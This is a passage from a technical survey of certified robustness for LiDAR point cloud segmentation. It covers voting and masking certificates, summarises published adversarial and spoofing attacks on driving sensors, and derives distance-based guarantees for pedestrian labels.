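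$$1-\binom{V-a}{k}\Big/\binom{V}{k}.$$

The label is safe if the winner's lead is at least twice this share. The cluster's size matters only in how many voxels it touches, not in how many points it contains.

A ball of points narrower than a voxel can touch at most eight voxels. If 400 voxels are occupied and each sample contains 16 of them, at most 28% of the samples include a touched voxel, so a lead of 56 percentage points is enough to guarantee the label, however many points the ball contains. Three such balls can touch 24 voxels and affect 64% of the samples, which is too many for any guarantee.

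The published proof counts only voxels that were occupied before the attack, but a cluster may also land in empty voxels and increase the number of possible samples. The condition still holds in that case, which can be derived by applying PointGuard's theorem to voxels instead of points. The paper does not include this derivation.

Denipitiyage and colleagues report accuracy under actual attacks, not certified accuracy. When the attacker added a single ball of points to ModelNet40 objects, their voting method with voxels of side 0.1 stayed at about 75% accuracy as the number of points in the ball grew, while PointGuard levelled off at 45%. With three clusters, the accuracy of an undefended PointNet fell to between 10% and 20%. On real scanned objects from ScanObjectNN, the voting method became less accurate as the clusters grew, and with 200 points per cluster it was about as accurate as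 PointGuard. All the attacks targeted the undefended PointNet, so clusters designed against the voting method might do more damage.

### One label for every point

Segmentation complicates voting because most samples don't contain the point that needs a label. A network can still label a pixel left out of an image because the pixel keeps its place in the grid, but a point left out of a cloud is missing from the input entirely.

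One solution is to give the network the missing point's position as a query. The network would process each group once, then predict a label at every query position from that group's features. For 120,000 points and 400 groups, this means 48 million predictions, though each can take little compute. The queries must not influence one another, or the attacker's added points would affect every run. A simpler solution is to label only the points in each group and let every other point copy the label of its nearest neighbour in that group. Either way, each vote depends only on one group and the position of the point being labelled.

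If the attacker moves the query point itself, its position changes in every run, so all the votes may change. The certificate can therefore cover only points that the attacker leaves in place.

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a vote certificate for individual labels. The method samples elements from several inputs at once, such as a camera image and a depth image, and uses the Holm correction to certify many labels together. An appendix extends the definitions to point clouds with added or deleted points, using the same matching rule derived earlier. Added points count as errors. If 80 of 100 points have certified correct labels, five additions lower the guaranteed accuracy to $80/105$, or 76%, and five deletions lower it to $75/95$, or 79%.

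MMCert tested segmentation only on road images from the KITTI dataset, with altered pixels. Its tests with added or deleted elements were on emotion recognition from video and sound. The road guarantees must also be small, because each image has 465,750 pixels and the experiments used 100 samples. These settings imply that even when all of a pixel's samples agree, its guarantee covers at most 17 altered pixels in each of the two images.

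No published experiment appears to certify per-point labels in a 3D cloud against added or deleted points. *Point-Selection Fine-Tuning Framework for Robust Point Cloud Classification* (2026) still cites PointGuard, which certifies the label of a whole object, as its example of certified robustness.

### Counting the labels that share corrupted groups

PointCert's fixed groups lead to a deterministic certificate for each point. The following is a derivation, not a published result. Let $V_n(c)$ be the number of groups that vote for class $c$ at point $n$, and let $y_n$ be the winning label. If the attacker makes at most $a$ additions and $d$ deletions, at most $a+d$ groups change. A point left in place keeps its label if

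$$2(a+d)\ \le\ V_n(y_n)-\max_{c\neq y_n}\big(V_n(c)+\mathbf{1}[y_n>c]\big).$$

The naive count is the number of points that meet this condition, minus $d$ for points that the attacker may delete. But the attacker has to choose one set of groups to corrupt for the whole cloud. The vote margin can therefore serve as the base certificate in the budget-allocation program described earlier, with groups in place of input elements.

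The program can also use the individual votes. Let $v_{n,g}$ be group $g$'s vote at point $n$, and let $z_g$ equal 1 if the attacker corrupts that group. The label can change to class $c$ only if

$$\sum_g z_g\Big(\mathbf{1}[v_{n,g}=y_n]+\mathbf{1}[v_{n,g}\neq c]\Big)\ >\ V_n(y_n)-V_n(c)-\mathbf{1}[y_n>c].$$

Corrupting a group that voted for the winner reduces the lead by 2, because the winner loses a vote and the rival gains one. Corrupting a group that voted for a third class reduces the lead by 1, and corrupting one that already voted for the rival does not reduce it. An upper bound on the attacker's total damage is the largest number of labels that can change with at most $a+d$ corrupted groups, plus $d$ for deleted points.

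For example, take five groups, two classes and five objects with 100 labels each. Three groups vote for the winning label on each object:

| Object | Groups that support its labels |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 1 |
| 5 | 5, 1, 2 |

One added point can corrupt any one group and flip a three-to-two vote. Every label is therefore vulnerable, and the naive count of certified labels is 0. But each group supports only three objects, so at most 300 labels can change, and the collective certificate guarantees that at least 200 will not.

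The collective certificate's gain over the naive count comes from disagreement between groups. If every group votes for the winning label at every point, all labels have the same margin and the same supporters, so the two certificates are equal. With two classes and no ties, more than half of the groups support each label, so at least one group supports more than half of all the labels. If every margin is a single vote, corrupting that group can change more than half of the labels. Larger gains would require a local network, in which a corrupted group could change its votes only near the altered point.

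*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) applies the same kind of program to an attacker who alters training data. A hash function divides the training examples into groups, a separate classifier is trained on each group, and the classifiers vote on every test example. Chen and colleagues prove that the program's count is tight if one knows only the groups and their votes. Solving the program exactly can take exponential time, so they split the test examples into small batches and add up the worst loss in each. This is sound because it lets the attacker choose separately for each batch. With batches of one example, it reduces to the naive count.

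Small objects are a serious problem for group votes in a driving scene. Suppose a scan has 120,000 points, 40 of them on a pedestrian. With 400 groups, about 90% would contain no pedestrian points, so most votes would be based on the query's position and the surrounding street. With eight groups, each would contain five pedestrian points on average, but even a unanimous vote could withstand at most four added points.

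### Hiding whole regions

If the attacker can act only in one small region, a defence can hide parts of the input and compare the model's outputs. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) does this for images. In its threat model, the attacker can change anything inside a rectangular patch of known size, placed anywhere in the image.

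Demasked Smoothing has two versions. The recovery version divides the image into vertical strips as wide as the patch and creates five masked copies, each showing every fifth strip. An inpainting network fills in the missing parts of each copy, and an ordinary segmentation network labels the result. The patch can touch at most two neighbouring strips, so it affects at most two copies. If all five copies agree on a pixel's label before an attack, at least three still give that label afterwards. In general, if a patch can affect at most $T$ of the $K$ copies, the proof requires $K\ge2T+1$.

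The detection version keeps the network's original output but raises an alert when the prediction on a masked copy disagrees. Each copy hides one vertical band, and the bands overlap enough that at least one covers the patch completely. For a patch 10 pixels wide, bands 30 pixels wide that start every 21 pixels are enough. If all the copies agree with the original output at a pixel before an attack, the attacker can't change that pixel's label without triggering an alert. The copy whose band covers the patch is identical before and after the attack, so its prediction stays the same and would disagree with a changed label.

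On ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes with 150 classes, the results for a transformer network were:

| | Recovery, patch covers 0.5% | Detection, patch covers 1% |
|---|---|---|
| mIoU without an attack | 24.9% | 53.1% |
| Pixels with a certified correct label | 46.2% | 63.6% |
| Certified recall, large classes | 41.3% | 57.3% |
| Certified recall, all classes | 13.0% | 32.6% |
| False alerts on correct pixels | none | 20.0% |

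Certified recall is the share of a class's true pixels that provably keep the correct label, averaged over classes. Recovery cut the mIoU by more than half even without an attack. It also protected large areas such as road and sky much better than small objects. Yatsura and colleagues note that a patch can completely cover a small object, so that nothing is left to recover its label from.

This idea needs several changes to apply to a LiDAR scan, and the following analysis is a derivation. An object one metre wide and 10 metres from the sensor covers an angle of about 5.7°, and its shadow falls behind it within the same angle. One could divide the scan into 60 sectors of 6° and show a different set of every fifth sector in each of five runs. The object and its shadow would then touch at most two neighbouring sectors, and so affect at most two runs, however many points the attacker added or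 deleted there. The same object at 5 metres would need sectors about twice as wide.

Removing a sector also removes the points that need labels. The model would have to either supply their positions as queries or fill in the scene and copy labels from the reconstructed points. The gaps between visible sectors would span 24°, or about 8 metres at 20 metres away. A network could often infer that a road continues across such a gap, but a pedestrian would be entirely missing from most runs, so the five runs would rarely agree on "pedestrian" and the method could not certify the label.

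Counting only the runs in which a point is visible would avoid this guesswork. In the detection version, however, every run that fully hides an attack right beside the point may also hide the point itself. The guarantee would then cover only attacks some distance away.

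## How far across a driving scene can points near one object change labels?

Published attacks show that a few small objects beside a road can change the labels of a parked car or of the road itself. For a strictly local network, a short proof gives a limit in metres on how far such an attack can reach, which success rates alone don't show.

### Small objects beside the road

The most direct evidence comes from Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks against LiDAR Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*. They searched for places where small objects would mislead a segmentation network. Each object appeared in the scan as a cluster of at most 10 points, no more than 30 cm across. In one attack they tried to make the network label a parked car as ground, and in the other, the road ahead as vegetation.

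On scans from SemanticKITTI, the attacker could place five clusters in an area of 45 by 45 metres in front of the sensor. The attacker could query the network but had no access to its internal details. The table shows the share of targeted points that received the attacker's chosen label, averaged over 20 scenes for each attack:

| Network | Car labelled as ground | Road labelled as vegetation |
|---|---|---|
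| PointNet | 82% | 78% |
| SqueezeSeg | 77% | 66% |
| Cylinder3D | 72% | 63% |
| PointNet++ | 69% | 60% |
| PointASNL | 62% | 58% |

Five clusters contain at most 50 points, about 0.04% of a 120,000-point scan. Clusters in random places had little effect, but two clusters in well-chosen positions were enough to change more than half of the car's labels. When Zhu and colleagues moved each cluster by 30 cm in a random direction, the attack still changed 61% of the car labels and 50% of the road labels on PointNet.

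The attack also worked outdoors. Zhu and colleagues put three pieces of cardboard on stands around a parked car and drove a LiDAR sensor towards it, from 20 metres away to 5 metres. Over 70 scans, PointNet labelled an average of 97.7% of the car's points as ground. In another test, cardboard on the pavement made PointNet label the surface ahead as vegetation.

Zhu and colleagues divided each scene into blocks of 15 by 15 metres and ran PointNet on each block separately. If the block borders and coordinates don't depend on the scan, a cluster can affect only its own block, so no changed label can be more than 21.2 metres away horizontally, the length of the block's diagonal. PointNet was still the easiest network to fool, so an attack can do severe damage even within a bounded receptive field.

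PointASNL was the hardest to attack, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to its use of both nearby and distant context. Distant context may make attacks harder in practice, but it also removes the distance limit that a proof needs.

Later attacks on LiDAR segmentation often target range images. According to *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation* (2025), attacks designed in 3D often lose their effect when the points are projected into a range image. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless had considerable success against SqueezeSeg, which uses this projection. The test framework in *LiDAR-SHIELD* (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues, 2026) attacks the range image directly and can alter any pixel. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (Bouras, Makris and colleagues, 2026) generates entire scans with a diffusion model steered towards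 segmentation errors. Both attacks can change the whole scan, so their success rates don't measure how far the effect of a local change spreads.

### How much of a scan a spoofer can change

An attacker can also spoof the sensor by sending it false signals instead of placing objects. Measurements of spoofing show how large an attack region a realistic certificate must allow for.

These limits have grown quickly. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) put the reliable maximum at 60 false points within an angle of 8°. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, injected more than 6,000 points across more than 80° on the Velodyne VLP-16, the sensor that earlier studies had used. They also tested six other sensors:

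| Sensor | Generation | False points injected |
|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | First | 6,523 |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | First | 9,711 |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Newer | 28 |
| Hesai XT32 | Newer | 113 |
| Intel Realsense L515 | Newer | 321 |
| Robosense Helios 5515 | Newer | 3,203 |
| Livox Horizon | Newer | 19,182 |

The false points covered 73° on the VLP-32c and less than 1° on the OS1-32. The paper's widths for the other newer sensors are doubtful, because it gives 103.4° for the Livox Horizon, whose field of view is only 81.7°.

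Newer sensors vary the timing of their laser pulses or give the pulses a recognisable pattern. These features prevented the attacker from choosing the shape of the false points, which was possible only on the VLP-16. They did not always keep the number of false points low, for example on the Livox Horizon. A certificate against a few dozen added points would therefore be far too weak for some sensors, both old and new.

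Spoofing can also remove real points. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, removed over 96% of the points in an area 20° wide and 16° high on three commercial sensors. Their equipment could aim at a car from 110 metres away while it travelled at 60 km/h.

Some attacks affect almost every direction at once. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) describes an electromagnetic attack that injected over 16,000 points across nearly 360°. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) reports that jamming can turn a point cloud into almost random noise. A distance-based guarantee does not protect against these attacks because they leave no part of the scan reliably unchanged.

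### A guarantee based on distance

The guarantee and the calculations that follow are derived here, not taken from published results. Schuchardt and colleagues proved a more general lemma for graphs, and the guarantee is its simplest case, where nothing in a label's receptive field changes.

As before, every allowed scan $P'$ agrees with the original scan $P$ outside the attack region $A$. Let $B(p,r)$ be the ball of radius $r$ around point $p$, and suppose that the label of $p$ depends only on points inside this ball, whichever allowed scan the network receives. If $p$ is more than $r$ metres from $A$, the ball contains no part of $A$, and therefore

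$$P'\cap B(p,r)=P\cap B(p,r)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f_p(P')=f_p(P),$$

where $f_p$ is the label of point $p$. Every label farther than $r$ from the attack region stays the same. The number of added points does not appear in the proof, so the result is the same for ten points or ten million. It needs no noisy runs, and it has no probability of error.

Finding a valid $r$ is the difficult part. The network must use only operations whose reach stays bounded when points appear or disappear, such as sparse voxel convolution on a fixed grid. In the earlier sparse U-Net example, two points could influence each other only if they were less than 5.4 metres apart along every axis. Their straight-line distance is then less than $5.4\sqrt3$, or about 9.4 metres, so $r=10$ is safe for that network.

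Take a scene of 100 by 100 metres and an attack region with a radius of 2 metres. With $r=10$, the labels at risk lie inside a disc with a radius of 12 metres, the exposed zone. Its area is

$$\pi(2+10)^2\approx452\text{ m}^2,$$

or 4.5% of the scene. Labels in the other 95.5% cannot change. Doubling $r$ to 20 metres raises the exposed area to 1,521 square metres, or 15.2%.

### Why 4.5% of the area can hold 41% of the points

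A LiDAR scan has many more points near the sensor than far away, so the share of labels at risk depends on how far the exposed zone is from the sensor. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, note the same imbalance for objects and so assess attacks on detectors by distance.

A simple model of flat ground shows how large the effect is. Suppose the sensor is 1.8 metres above the ground in the centre of the scene, and its beams are evenly spaced in angle down to 25° below the horizon. As the sensor turns, each beam draws a ring of points on the ground, with the same number of points in every ring. The number of points between distances $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ is then proportional to

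$$\arctan\frac{1.8}{\rho_1}-\arctan\frac{1.8}{\rho_2}.$$

Half of the ground points within 50 metres of the sensor are less than 7.5 metres from it. If the centre of the attack region is 10 metres away, the exposed zone contains about 41% of the ground points. At 30 metres, a zone of the same size contains only 1.4%.

A certificate should therefore count the points in the actual scan instead of reporting an area. Counting them takes little computation, since it only requires the distance from each point to the attack region.

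### Shadows and spoofed sectors

So far the attack region has been a disc, but for a solid object it must also include the shadow behind the object. As *Navigating Threats* (2024) explains, many vehicles' sensors record only the strongest return for each laser beam, so an object that blocks a beam replaces the return from whatever was behind it.

Zhu and colleagues covered only part of this effect in their digital tests. They checked that nothing would hide the added clusters from the sensor, but left the points behind the clusters in place. In their outdoor tests, the cardboard also cast real shadows.

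Points can appear in a shadow as well as disappear. If an attacker moves a parked van, the sensor records the wall it was hiding. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) shows that mirrors can also add points, creating false objects as well as hiding real ones. The sensor calculates positions as if the laser beam travelled in a straight line, so it places the reflected return behind the mirror. The proof covers these cases if it allows any change within the shadow.

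A low object casts a short shadow on the ground. With the sensor at 1.8 metres, a thin board 1 metre high and 10 metres away hides the ground behind it out to 22.5 metres from the sensor. An object at least as tall as the sensor hides everything at ground level behind it, out to the edge of the scene.

The table gives the exposed area for $r=10$, with the sensor in the centre of the 100 by 100 metre scene and the attack in the direction of the middle of one side. For spoofing, the altered region is a sector covering every distance from the sensor, because false points can appear at many depths.

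| Altered region | Exposed area | Share of the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Disc of radius 2 m, no shadow | 452 m² | 4.5% |
| The same disc with a full shadow, 30 m from the sensor | 730 m² | 7.3% |
| The same disc with a full shadow, 10 m from the sensor | 1,530 m² | 15.3% |
| Sector 20° wide | 1,610 m² | 16.1% |
| Sector 83° wide | 3,640 m² | 36.4% |
| All directions | 10,000 m² | 100% |

At 10 metres, the shadow more than triples the exposed area. The number of exposed points grows much less, because most of the added area is far from the sensor, where points are sparse. In the flat-ground model, the share of exposed ground points rises only from 41% to 44%. But the added points may include the few that lie on a distant pedestrian.

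### Range images and merged sweeps

In a range image, receptive fields are limited in angle but not in metres. Suppose a segmentation network has a field 483 pixels wide, the width calculated earlier for the image classifier ResNet-50, on a range image with 2,048 columns. The field extends about 42° to each side of a labelled pixel. An object with a radius of 2 metres, 10 metres from the sensor, spans 23°. The exposed sector is then about 108° wide and covers 32% of the scene, compared with 15.3% for the strictly local network. The object's shadow adds nothing because it lies in the same pixels as the object.

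Some systems merge several sensor sweeps into one cloud to get more points. The altered region must then cover the changes in every sweep. According to *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment*, the SemanticKITTI sensor makes 10 sweeps per second and the nuScenes sensor makes 20. At 10 sweeps per second, five merged sweeps span 0.4 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 5.6 metres.

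The shadow of the attacker's object moves as the car passes, even if the object stays still. If the object is 10 metres to the side of the car, its shadow on a wall 20 metres behind the object moves about 11 metres between the first and last sweep. The merged cloud may have gaps or altered points anywhere along that stretch, so the proof must use the combined area of all five shadows. False points from a single spoofed sweep also remain in the merged cloud until that sweep drops out.

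### When the attacker chooses the location

A certificate for one known attack region is useful for analysing a particular roadside object. An attacker usually has a choice of places, however. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of altered regions that the attacker may choose from, with their shadows included, and let $T$ be a set of target points that the attacker cannot move or delete. Since only one region applies at a time,

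$$\text{labels kept}\ \ge\ |T|-\max_{A\in\mathcal{A}}\big|\{p\in T:\ \operatorname{dist}(p,A)\le r\}\big| .$$

This is a collective certificate. If the attacker can act anywhere, every point lies in the exposed zone of some possible attack, so the naive count of certified points is zero. The collective certificate subtracts only the points in the most crowded exposed zone from the total.

In the flat-ground model without shadows, an attack centred on the sensor would expose 72% of the ground points. If the attacker must stay at least 10 metres away, the worst location exposes 41%, so at least 59% of the labels cannot change. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on where the attacker is allowed to act.

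Software can cover every possible location by checking a grid. If the grid centres are 1 metre apart, every location is within 0.71 metres of one of them. For an attack without shadows, the software can enlarge the exposed radius from 12 to 12.71 metres, count the points around each centre, and use the largest count as an upper limit for all locations. Shadows need a wider margin because a small movement near the sensor can shift the far end of a shadow by several metres.

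With $k$ attack regions, the number of exposed points is at most $k$ times the worst number for one region, and it is smaller when the exposed zones overlap. Zhu and colleagues' five clusters each fit inside a disc with a radius of 0.2 metres, so with $r=10$ and no shadows, together they expose at most $5\pi(10.2)^2$, or about 1,630 square metres. This leaves at least 83.7% of a 100 by 100 metre scene unaffected, but the attacker would place the clusters around the car, exposing all its labels.

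Labels inside an exposed zone can still have other certificates. For instance, if the attack is also limited in how many points it can change, a vote over groups of points might protect some of those labels.

### What a pedestrian's labels need

A percentage for the whole scene guarantees very little about a small object. A pedestrian with 40 points makes up 0.03% of a scan of 120,000 points. A certificate that 99.9% of labels stay the same allows 120 changes, enough to relabel every point on three such pedestrians.

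The target set $T$ should therefore contain the points of one object. If every point on the pedestrian is more than $r$ metres from the altered region, all 40 labels stay the same. If 10 of the points are within $r$ metres of it, the guarantee covers only the other 30.

Such partial results will be rare. A pedestrian is usually less than a metre across, so with $r=10$ its points have almost the same receptive field. Depending on its distance, an attack region could normally change either all of the pedestrian's labels or none of them. If the attacker can stand beside the pedestrian, a guarantee based only on distance covers none of these labels.

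A useful guarantee is a list of the places from which an attack cannot succeed. For an attack region with a radius of 2 metres, the centre must be more than 12 metres from every point on the pedestrian, and the shadow must stay more than 10 metres from those points. If the pedestrian is 30 metres from the sensor and the attacker's object is 10 metres from the sensor, the object must be at least 31° to the side of the line from the sensor to the pedestrian. Closer to that line, its shadow would come too near the pedestrian, even though the object itself is more than 12 metres away.

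Collective counting becomes more useful when the scene contains several people. Suppose five pedestrians are all more than 24 metres apart. An exposed disc with a radius of 12 metres can reach at most one of them, so an attack without a shadow leaves every label on at least four pedestrians unchanged. With a shadow, one object might expose several people lined up behind one another as seen from the sensor.

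All these guarantees preserve the network's predictions, including its mistakes. *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment*, a 2026 study of coarse labels and sensor corruptions, shows why this matters for people. It grouped the usual classes into seven broad ones, so confusing a car with a truck no longer counted as an error. On SemanticKITTI, FRNet reached an mIoU of 83.3% on these broad classes, compared with 87.3% for MinkowskiNet, largely because FRNet did poorly on people and cyclists.

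Every network in the study lost considerable accuracy on scans with corruptions such as fog, snow or missing beams. Proving that a label will stay the same does not help a pedestrian whom the network has already mislabelled in fog.

### From a certificate to security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security. A certificate does not show whether a label is correct. It also does not show whether someone has already altered the input, since an attacked input can also be certified. Cullen and colleagues also warn that access to certificates can help an attacker search for successful attacks.

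The distance guarantee avoids part of this problem because it holds for any two scans that differ only inside the altered region. It therefore applies even when the vehicle receives only the attacked scan. Every point more than $r$ metres from the altered region gets the same label that the clean scan would have produced.

But the location of that region is usually unknown. It may be safe to assume that there is only one, with a radius of 2 metres, and therefore that most labels are unaffected, but a particular pedestrian's label could still be wrong. Relying on that label requires evidence, perhaps from another sensor, that no attack is close to the pedestrian or to the line of sight. It also requires evidence that the attack is local, which the electromagnetic and jamming attacks are not.

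No published work appears to provide a collective certificate for a full LiDAR scene. A single, limited search on 6 December 2026 for preprints from 2025 onwards found none, but it may have missed relevant work. The closest result was Massena and colleagues' work on images.
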